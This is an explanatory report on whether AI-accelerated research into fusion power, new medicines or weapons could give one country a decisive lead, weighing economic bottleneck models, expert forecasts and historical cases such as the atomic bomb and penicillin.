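# Fusion power, new drugs and advanced weapons: could AI-driven breakthroughs give one country a decisive lead?

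## The claim and what a decisive lead would require

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some kinds of scientific research. Some officials and AI researchers think this could lead the country that is ahead in AI to a breakthrough, such as working fusion power, a wave of new medicines or a new class of weapon, that would put it beyond the reach of its rivals. For that to happen, AI has to make the breakthrough come sooner, and the leader has to turn it into lasting power before its rivals match it. The leader can gain little if everyone else has the same breakthrough a few months later.

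### Who makes the claim

Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, made the economic version of the claim in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. He said the most important thing is to get there first and turn AI into real advances quickly. Whoever "goes quiet" to put fusion energy on the grid, or to develop a $500 electric car, "can own the economy of the world". The car example suggests he meant a product so cheap that nobody else could compete with it. This is only an informed opinion. The paper doesn't estimate how long such ownership would last, and none of its interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict the future of AI and security.

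Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, presented the military version of the claim to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. Mitre warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or better ability across a wide range of mental tasks, might bring the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon". His example is software so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one first strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. He also raised a good objection to the idea, which is that the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than reaching the breakthrough first.

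Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, perhaps even against nuclear-armed states.

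Aschenbrenner argues that a decisive lead requires superiority in everything at once, because a country that falls behind on one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, can make up for it elsewhere. His argument is therefore weaker support than it seems for the idea that fusion or one weapon alone would settle a contest between great powers.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI takes over the work of improving AI, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its better AI to design and mass-produce new weapons, and neutralises its opponents with little loss to itself. The paper contrasts this with the "replacement doctrine", in which AI will do much of the work people now do, faster and more cheaply, but will not produce a military technology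 that lets one actor prevail over all others. The survey records who holds each view but does not test which is right.

### From world domination to a decisive lead

The concept behind these arguments comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its superiority, in technology and other respects, is great enough for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* starts from this definition. Bostrom was thinking of a single AI project rather than a country. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his chapter as arguing that such a project wins if its lead over the next one is large enough. Past gaps between leading projects and their followers ranged from a few months to a few years. Faster AI progress would widen the gap, and the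 spread of ideas would narrow it.

Domination is a high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* distinguishes it from the power to destroy, since a state with a handful of nuclear missiles can wreck cities without dominating anyone. The entry also notes that the advantage depends on the period, because a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. A lower bar is more useful for relations between countries. A lead is decisive if rivals can neither resist it nor catch up before the leading country has used it to lasting effect.

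A decisive economic lead could come from size alone. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone, provided that growth keeps accelerating after AGI and the country tries hard to pull ahead. If other economies stood still, a country that started with a quarter of world output would have to triple its economy even to equal the rest of the world combined, and grow it about 300-fold to reach 99%. A more modest economic lead would rest on control of something other countries cannot do without, so that the leading country could pressure them by threatening to withhold it.

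A military lead is decisive if the country that holds it can defeat or disarm a rival with losses it is willing to accept. A rival that knows this may give way without a fight.

In a reply to Grace's summary, AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that technology often produces either outcome. He argues that new technologies usually spread worldwide because an invention is more valuable when it is widely used, so its owner sells or leases it. War is a partial exception because a sale may strengthen the enemy, but even then coalition members share technology with each other. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. RAND describes the same dispute as it applies to countries. One view is that AGI will transform economies but rivals will invest and imitate, so early leads will erode and only the speed is uncertain. The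 other is that AGI may allow a leader to entrench its position permanently.

### How each candidate would act on power

**Fusion** joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. The easiest reaction uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which merge into helium and release a fast neutron. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei. The missing mass appears as energy, and the neutron carries about four fifths of it. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and no solid wall can hold it. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields.

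Two measures of fusion success are easy to confuse. Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. Plant gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it consumes. Suppose a hypothetical plant delivers 50 megawatts of heat to its plasma at a Q of 10. The plasma releases 500 megawatts, so the plant collects 550 megawatts of heat. Turbines that convert 40% of that heat to electricity produce 220 megawatts. But heating equipment that is 40% efficient draws 125 megawatts, and magnets, cooling and pumps might draw another 45. The plant gain is then 220 divided by 170, or about 1.3. At a Q of 2, the same plant would produce 60 megawatts and consume 170, even though the fuel would release twice the energy used to heat it.

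Fusion would affect national power through the cost of energy. Cheap, plentiful electricity would make heavy industry and the data centres that run AI cheaper to operate, and a country that no longer imports fuel is harder to blockade. As a precedent for the blockade effect, Pruet and colleagues mention the Haber-Bosch process, a German method of making ammonia from air that reduced the country's reliance on natural saltpetre for explosives. They class it as a "slow-burn" disturbance of alliances and power. But a working fusion plant gives its owner no economic lead if it costs more than a rival's gas, solar or nuclear plant.

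**New medicines** would add to a country's power through health and trade. Healthier people work longer and cost less to care for, foreign patients pay for patented drugs, and a government could in principle withhold a cure from other countries. A candidate drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests for early signs that the drug works in patients, often a few hundred. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in many patients, sometimes thousands, to prove that it benefits them. Regulators then decide whether doctors may prescribe it.

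**Weapons** work by coercion, through use or threat. The main obstacle to this between nuclear powers is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An attacker who expects devastating retaliation gains nothing by striking first, however good its other weapons are. Missile submarines are central to this capability because they are hard to find, and Pruet and colleagues count three NATO countries and Russia among the states that rely on that concealment. They imagine AI making undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have gone through a century of development, while the newest American submarines, which planners expect to serve until late in the century, would still be entering service. This thought experiment illustrates pace and gives no evidence that a sensor able to find these submarines is possible.

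### From discovery to a rival's response

A discovery changes the balance between countries only after a series of further steps, and these look different for each candidate.

| Step | Fusion power | New medicine | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A way to keep plasma hot and stable | A molecule that acts on a disease | A new physical or software method |
| Prototype | An experimental machine with Q above 1 | Animal tests and first human doses | A working test model |
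| Proof | A pilot plant with plant gain well above 1 | Phase 2 and phase 3 trials | Tests against realistic defences |
| Production | Many plants, with parts and fuel for all of them | Approved factories | Manufacture in quantity |
| Use | A large share of the grid | Treatment of millions of patients | Trained units with a doctrine for it |
| Rival's response | Copying, purchase, tariffs | Copying, licensing, competing drugs | Copying, countermeasures, attack |

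Deployment here begins only at the row for use, when the technology operates at a scale that a nation would notice. A country may lead in one row and trail in another. In a paper on AI itself, RAND similarly separates the race to develop AGI from the races to use AI in the armed forces and to adopt it across the economy. Pruet and colleagues interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who considers the military's ability to absorb AI more important than the technology. He compares an armed force without that ability to a person with a wired jaw in front of a feast.

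The table also shows the limits of Fitch's idea of going quiet. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will let a country keep important scientific discoveries inside a data centre. Even if it does, a power station is visible from the air and a phase 3 trial recruits hundreds of patients, so secrecy mainly protects the early steps. Cyberweapons are the exception, because a team can discover, test and copy them without leaving the building.

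A rival can also respond before the end of the chain. Pruet and colleagues reason that if AI brings its benefits gradually, a trailing country loses more by attacking the leader than by living with its lead. If a small lead suddenly brings decisive advantage, the trailing country has a stronger motive to strike before that happens. The danger may arise even if countries only believe that a lead would be decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that a race driven by the expectation of an enduring first-mover advantage poses serious security risks for the United States.

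### The exclusive period

The exclusive period runs from when one country deploys a technology to when the first rival deploys an equivalent. It equals the leader's head start, plus the years of work the rival still needs, minus the years the leader still needs.

Suppose that one country develops the necessary AI in January 2028 and its rival does so in July 2028, and that both then need eight years to build, test and produce the technology. The leader deploys it in January 2036 and the rival in July 2036, so the leader has a monopoly for six months. A long development period does not by itself lengthen that monopoly, because it delays both countries equally. But it does give the rival eight years to watch the leader and copy or steal its work.

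Three things can extend the six months. The lead may compound. If better AI cuts the leader's remaining work to five years while the rival's stays at eight, the exclusive period grows to three and a half years. The rival may also lack factories, specialists or materials. If it needs twelve years while the leader still needs eight, the period is four and a half years. Finally, someone may stop the rival by embargo, sabotage or force, and the period then lasts as long as the obstruction does.

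The sum can also be negative. If the rival needs only seven years, it deploys six months before the country that was ahead in AI. This could realistically happen with anything that depends on construction. Aschenbrenner himself observed in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

Believers and sceptics disagree most sharply about whether a lead compounds. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that spying and imitation happen at human speed, so a country whose AI is rapidly improving itself would advance faster than rivals could copy it. The commenter thinks a head start of years would be enough, and one of months might be, as long as nobody attacks or blockades the leader. The argument is stronger for software than for reactors and drug trials, where bottlenecks, the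 steps that AI speeds up little, slow the leader too.

A short lead in time can still be a large lead in technology. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years, which matches Aschenbrenner's figure, would equal the 20-to-30-year technology gap of the Gulf War. This holds only if factories and armies also turn the new designs into equipment ten times as fast.

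How long a country needs exclusive use of a breakthrough depends on what it wants to do with it. A cyber strike could be over in days, so a monopoly of a few months might be enough, though Danzig, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, calls the first-mover advantage in cyber "significant but perishable". Six months of exclusive fusion power would barely be long enough to connect the first plants to the grid, and reshaping world industry with cheap electricity would take years and a great many plants.

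### What AI can do in research, and what counts as evidence

As of October 2026, the strongest AI systems search scientific literature, propose hypotheses, write and run research code and prove new mathematical results, mostly under human direction. Specialised models have already made large advances in prediction. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calculates that, at the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have matched the AlphaFold system's accuracy in predicting protein shapes until the 2070s. It also credits AI with nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, against about 2,500 a year by older methods. These predicted shapes and compounds still have to be turned into drugs and into materials such as armour plate. The paper also argues that a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking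 a code, while AI can generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. This works where a computer can check the answer cheaply, as in codebreaking, but much less well where the check requires building a power plant or running a trial with thousands of patients. As of November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they added that a country with one would keep it secret.

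Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, but none covers the whole chain from AI-driven breakthrough to decisive lead. Economic models show which assumptions make a lead grow or fade, but not which of those assumptions are true. Historical cases show how long past monopolies lasted, but research moved more slowly then. Plasma experiments and trials of AI-designed drugs measure what AI contributes at particular steps, while construction projects and procurement records show the costs and delays of the steps after discovery. Economic data help set limits on estimates of what cheaper energy or better health could be worth. Wargames explore conflicts that have not happened, and their results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. Forecasts collect judgements about future events from people who may share blind spots.

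## Economic models of how far faster research speeds deployment

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how many of the steps from research to deployment AI would speed up, and about whether the time saved would let a country that leads in AI pull away from the others.

### The serial formula

When each step of a project has to wait for the one before it, the total time is the sum of each step's duration divided by its speed-up:

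T = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

Here d is the time a step would take without AI, and s is the factor by which AI speeds it up. Suppose a technology takes 12 years, with 3 for discovery and 9 for testing, construction and production. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls to 3/10 + 9, or 9.3 years, and the overall speed-up is 12/9.3, or 1.29. Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law.

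| What AI speeds up | Total years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1.00 |
| Discovery, tenfold | 9.3 | 1.29 |
| Discovery, to no time at all | 9 | 1.33 |
| Later steps only, twofold | 7.5 | 1.60 |
| Discovery tenfold and later steps twofold | 4.8 | 2.50 |

In this example, doubling the speed of the later steps would save more time than making discovery instant. Faster discovery alone would give the leader at most 2.7 years of exclusive use, because even a rival that had no AI and learned nothing from the leader would deploy after 12 years.

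The formula assumes that steps do not overlap, that each succeeds at the first attempt, and that AI never makes a step unnecessary. Real projects depart from all three assumptions, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about how large those departures are.

### The optimistic case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic estimate in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His full definition, which he repeats in the later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and mathematics.

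Amodei applies to intelligence the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from more thinking. He expects such limits to slow research a lot at first, and AI to find ways around some of them later, for example by developing cell experiments that answer questions that used to require live animals.

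His tenfold figure rests on the claim that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries also came from small, poorly funded projects, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than resources.

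CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity in hindsight because it worked. Nobody keeps a list of ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s but would have wasted a decade of a laboratory's time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay a cleverer researcher would have avoided.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take a minimum time that more thinking cannot shorten. If each round of dependent experiments takes at least a year, a laboratory can complete up to ten rounds in ten years but only one in a single year, however many projects it runs in parallel. He also argues that much of the length of clinical trials comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, so better drugs would pass faster.

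In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. In a footnote quoted there, Amodei accepts that AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. If extra intelligence adds less and less to research, a country with slightly worse AI will not make discoveries much more slowly than its rivals.

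### Diffusion at the speed of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, adoption by people and firms, and the wider changes in organisations and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation to take decades even if the invention of AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They think progress depends on repeated contact between research and real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges from a research laboratory in relative isolation.

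Their evidence for slow diffusion is mostly about AI itself. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even when AI is easy to get, people may not use it much. A survey from August 2024, now two years old, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

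AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Trial and error is also slow for fusion plants and new drugs, because engineers have to build a plant before they can learn from its faults, and societies limit how fast anyone may experiment on people.

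Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits weapons less well. A ministry of defence can order its forces to adopt a weapon, and a government at war accepts failures that a hospital regulator would not. A power plant designed with AI also doesn't require millions of office workers to change their habits. Some of the delays they describe would therefore affect AI as a product more than the things AI helps to invent. They also present their view as the median outcome, without probabilities, so it allows for faster paths.

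### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model bottlenecks across the whole economy. They treat production as a large set of tasks that all have to be done, where more of one task makes up only poorly for too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well one task can make up for another. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

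They then ask what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American output. At a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might make up a third of the economy. At the authors' preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 18%.

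The serial formula is the special case where σ is one half, which reduces the expression to 1/(1 − s). Discovery takes up a quarter of the 12-year project, so s is 0.25 and the limit is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, as in the table above.

The result depends heavily on σ. Automating the same third of the economy multiplies output by 1.5 at a σ of 0.5 and by 3.38 at a σ of 0.75. If a country that begins with a quarter of world output automates all of this work while output elsewhere stays the same, its share rises to 28% at a σ of 0.3, which would hardly change the balance of power. At a σ of 0.75, its share rises to 53%, making its economy larger than all the others combined.

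Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, which brings more automation, but ideas become harder to find. Using a value from earlier studies, they assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research effort. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. In that version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. The model stops being useful at that point, since no real economy can have infinite income.

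In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large gains have to wait until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones reaches this conclusion even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

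Weak links also make harm easier, because an attacker needs to break only one link while a builder needs them all to hold. Jones gives the example of someone misusing an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Bottlenecks that delay fusion power and new medicines may therefore give little protection against a cyberweapon.

Critics think bottlenecks will be less lasting than these models assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to this point, with economists treating weak links as serious constraints on growth and people in AI companies expecting large effects within years or decades. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

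Even if that forecast is right, a short lead would not be decisive. If two otherwise equal economies both grow by 30% a year, a one-year lead makes one 30% larger than the other, and a six-month lead makes it 14% larger.

### Research or the whole economy

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their view challenges the idea of a breakthrough that changes the balance of power, which assumes that AI matters most through research.

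Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. Researchers spend much of the day on tasks other than reasoning, such as seeing long projects through, working with images and instruments, and keeping track of a lot of information. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI able to replace a researcher completely could also do most other jobs, and that doing those jobs would create far more value than automating research alone.

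If they are right, the country that uses AI in the most offices, factories and warehouses will gain the most. It could grow faster than its rivals even if it fell behind them in discovery. This fits the weak-links model, in which automating more tasks brings larger gains than perfecting a few.

But their argument is about economic value, which military power does not follow so closely. A new way to find submarines might add almost nothing to national output and still change what a government dares to do. Their argument therefore weakens the case that fusion or medicine could give a country a decisive lead, since these affect power largely through the economy, more than it weakens the same case for weapons.

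### Ways around the bottlenecks

Optimists answer that AI can also shorten or remove the slow steps, for example by replacing physical tests with simulation. Generous and colleagues report that FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. They estimate that faster computers alone would not have achieved this speedup until 2045. They treat weather modeling as representative of the complex physics calculations behind much of modern weaponry.

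Under the serial formula, if calculation takes six months of a 12-year project, making it 45,000 times faster saves only about six months. Simulation saves much more when engineers trust it enough to skip tests. Suppose the nine years after discovery include four years of testing, and simulation replaces half of it. If discovery is also ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years, which is 1.64 times as fast. That trust is harder to build for fusion than for weather forecasting. Forecasters have decades of records to learn from and can check each forecast the next day, but no one has records from a fleet of working fusion plants.

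Another way is to make many attempts at once. If an approach takes ten years to try and has a 10% chance of success, a team that tries approaches one after another will need 100 years on average to succeed. A country that starts 22 independent attempts together has a 90% chance that at least one succeeds within ten years. But it has to pay for all 22, and each attempt still takes ten years.

This limit almost disappears in codebreaking and other work that a computer can check in minutes. Generous and colleagues also count the design of shaped charges, explosives that focus their blast to pierce armour, among problems whose solutions are easy to check. AI may also find combinations of ideas that people miss. They cite materials science research which found that discoveries came much more slowly when the people who held the necessary ideas were several acquaintances apart. But the work that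 follows an idea can still be slow. In one of their examples, even modest changes to existing American nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

The most ambitious way to speed deployment is to automate the physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call the result an "industrial explosion", in which AI-directed robots build more robots and factories, which then build still more. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's military version, in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

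The pace of an industrial explosion depends on how quickly the robots multiply. A stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every five years grows only fourfold. The robots also need metal, electricity, land and chips, so mines and power stations have to grow with them. An industrial explosion would relieve the construction bottleneck for fusion and weapons, but it would do much less for a medicine whose effect takes five years to appear in a patient. It would also come late for a country that wants to use its AI lead immediately, because existing factories would have to build the first generations of robots.

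### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson argues, in a piece published by Forethought, that one country could outgrow the world. The argument depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If growth is steady, a fixed lead in time keeps the ratio between two economies constant, but if growth accelerates, the ratio widens because the leader spends the extra time growing faster than the follower has ever grown.

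In a simple illustration, with numbers chosen for easy calculation, a leading country's economy doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. The rest of the world acts as a single bloc and follows the same path one year later.

| Years from the start | Leader's economy | Follower's economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
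| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 |

Even without a war or trade embargo, the leader grows from slightly larger than the follower to three times its size, though the follower is never more than a year behind.

But the ratio becomes extreme only at the very end. For the leader to produce 99% of the combined output in this example, its economy would have to grow 784-fold and be doubling about every two days. Factories and power stations cannot grow that fast with any known technology. If growth stops accelerating earlier, for example at a doubling time of a year, the ratio settles at two. How far one country can outgrow the others therefore depends more on how fast growth can become before it reaches physical limits than on the length of the country's lead.

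A longer lead, or a leader that starts out much larger, would reach a given ratio sooner. Several other things would keep the leader from reaching it. The follower might buy, copy or steal the leader's technology and shorten the delay. The leader might sell its technology for profit, or spend its new income on consumption instead of building more factories. It might also run short of something and have to import it from the countries it is trying to outgrow. And in one of the cases that Jones and Tonetti model, a few tasks always need people, so growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

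Attack is another risk. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map how two competing countries build up AI and try to obstruct each other. Chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers all limit growth, and each takes a different time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity to run them. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising rapidly at first and then levelling off as resources run short. Foreign supplies can delay the levelling-off, while an adversary can bring it forward, as in their example of Iran using drones against data centres. Their model has no calibrated numbers and rests on assumptions about AI as an instrument of national power, so it cannot be used to predict when growth would level off. It does contradict the idea that a leader can accelerate undisturbed for years.

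### How long a lead in AI lasts

All of these arguments assume that one country has better AI than its rivals, but that lead may be short. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues observed that only a few countries produced the most advanced models, but that many groups were not far behind. Three months earlier, Generous and colleagues had written much the same about open models, which anyone can download and run. "Not far behind" is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the leaders are not out of reach. By contrast, an Anthropic pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues had predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds.

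A short lead in AI produces a short lead in discovery. If a rival in the 12-year project gets equivalent AI six months after the leader, it does the first six months of the three-year discovery stage at the old speed. AI then does the remaining two and a half years' work in three months. The rival finishes discovery nine months after the start and the leader after about three and a half months, a gap of a little over five months. Both still have nine years of testing and building to do.

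What a country can do with AI models depends on its chips and electricity as well as on the models themselves. A rival that downloads an open model still needs both to run it, and a country with more of them can run more copies. Pruet and colleagues regard it as an open question whether ten times the computing power would let a country make discoveries decisively faster. The example of parallel attempts suggests that the answer depends on the type of problem. Ten times as many attempts would raise the chance of success from 90% to almost 100%, but if each attempt takes ten years, the result comes no sooner. In codebreaking, where an attempt takes minutes, a country with the same advantage could find the answer first.

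Pruet and colleagues also note that a small lead may be broad, because AI systems have so far tended to improve at mathematics, programming, writing and other tasks together. The first group to cross one threshold of ability may therefore be the first to cross many. But progress may also be uneven, with extraordinary ability in a few areas such as cybersecurity. That would favour the candidate technologies that depend on those areas.

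### What is measured and what is guessed

Pruet and colleagues wrote in 2026 that each new result strengthened the case that AI has a substantial effect on science, but that there were "very few measurements" of its size and no sound way to project it forward. Estimates by informed people differ widely. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose company aims to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who hypothesize that AI could slow science down if its accurate predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer.

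The clearest successes are in mathematics and computing, where checking is quick. A mathematician or a program can verify a proof without building anything. Generous and colleagues report that models are now so good at mathematics that experts struggle to write hard enough tests for them. Results in the physical sciences take longer to confirm. Pruet and colleagues describe AI as promising in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. These could help to detect submarines, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. A model may propose thousands of candidates overnight, but a laboratory still has to make each one and cool it down. The serial formula therefore cannot simply use a speed-up measured on proofs as the speed-up for reactor materials.

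Most of the numbers in the economic models are even less certain. Amodei calls his tenfold acceleration a guess and says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list of expected medical advances. Davidson's argument depends on a rate of acceleration that no one can observe yet, because no country has automated its whole economy. Pruet and colleagues cite modelling by Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years, but the modelling assumes that training AGI takes only 2,500 times as much computing as the largest models had used by then.

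Jones and Tonetti have the most data, and they are frank about the gaps. They asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines took over each year, a step they call "heroic", and chose the rate at which people improve at their tasks, 0.5% a year, by introspection. They set the share of tasks that will never be automated at 3% in one version and zero in another to show what difference it makes. In the slow scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated past automation by a factor of two, the lower limit for that figure falls to 0.1, and most of the historical advantage of machines behind their forecasts could disappear. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, it rises to 6.2. The forecasts also change between drafts. The March 2026 version has growth of 9.6% in 2040 in the fast scenario, while Bayesian Investor cites 13% for what appears to be the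 same case.

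## Historical cases of breakthroughs that shifted national power

The economic models don't establish how long a country needs to turn a discovery into national power or how soon its rivals follow, but past breakthroughs provide actual figures. Four resemble today's candidates. The atomic bomb was a new weapon, penicillin a new medicine and nuclear fission a new source of electricity. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia using nitrogen from the air, freed a country from dependence on an essential import, as fusion might.

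| Case | Discovery | First use | Mass use | Rivals' match | Discovery to mass use | Mass use to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | December 1938 | August 1945 | 1948 | 1952 | about 10 years | about 4 years |
| Haber-Bosch process | July 1909 | September 1913 | 1917 | 1921 to 1924 | about 8 years | 4 to 7 years |
| Penicillin | September 1928 | February 1941 | 1944 | about 1948 to 1950 | about 16 years | 4 to 6 years |
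| Fission power | December 1938 | June 1954 | mid-1980s | mid-1980s | over 45 years | none |

The last two dates in each row involve some judgement. For the bomb, they are when the United States and then, by later estimates, the Soviet Union had 50 weapons. The gap between the first American test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949 is also four years. For ammonia, they are when Germany's giant Leuna works opened and when the first industrial plants opened in the United States and Britain. For penicillin, mass use means there was enough for the Allied armies, and Germany and Japan are counted as matching that when they began large-scale production. For fission power, mass use means that reactors supply more than half of a country's electricity.

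Haber-Bosch is the only one of these cases in which the country that made the discovery also deployed it first. German chemists discovered fission, but the United States built the first atomic bomb. Researchers at a British laboratory discovered penicillin, and American factories supplied most of it.

### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and published the result within weeks. Physicists in all the major powers therefore learned of it at about the same time. The United States built an atomic bomb first largely because it could afford the factories. More than four fifths of the roughly $2 billion that the Manhattan Project spent by the end of 1945 went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4%. Faster progress in physics would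 have done little to shorten the construction of those plants.

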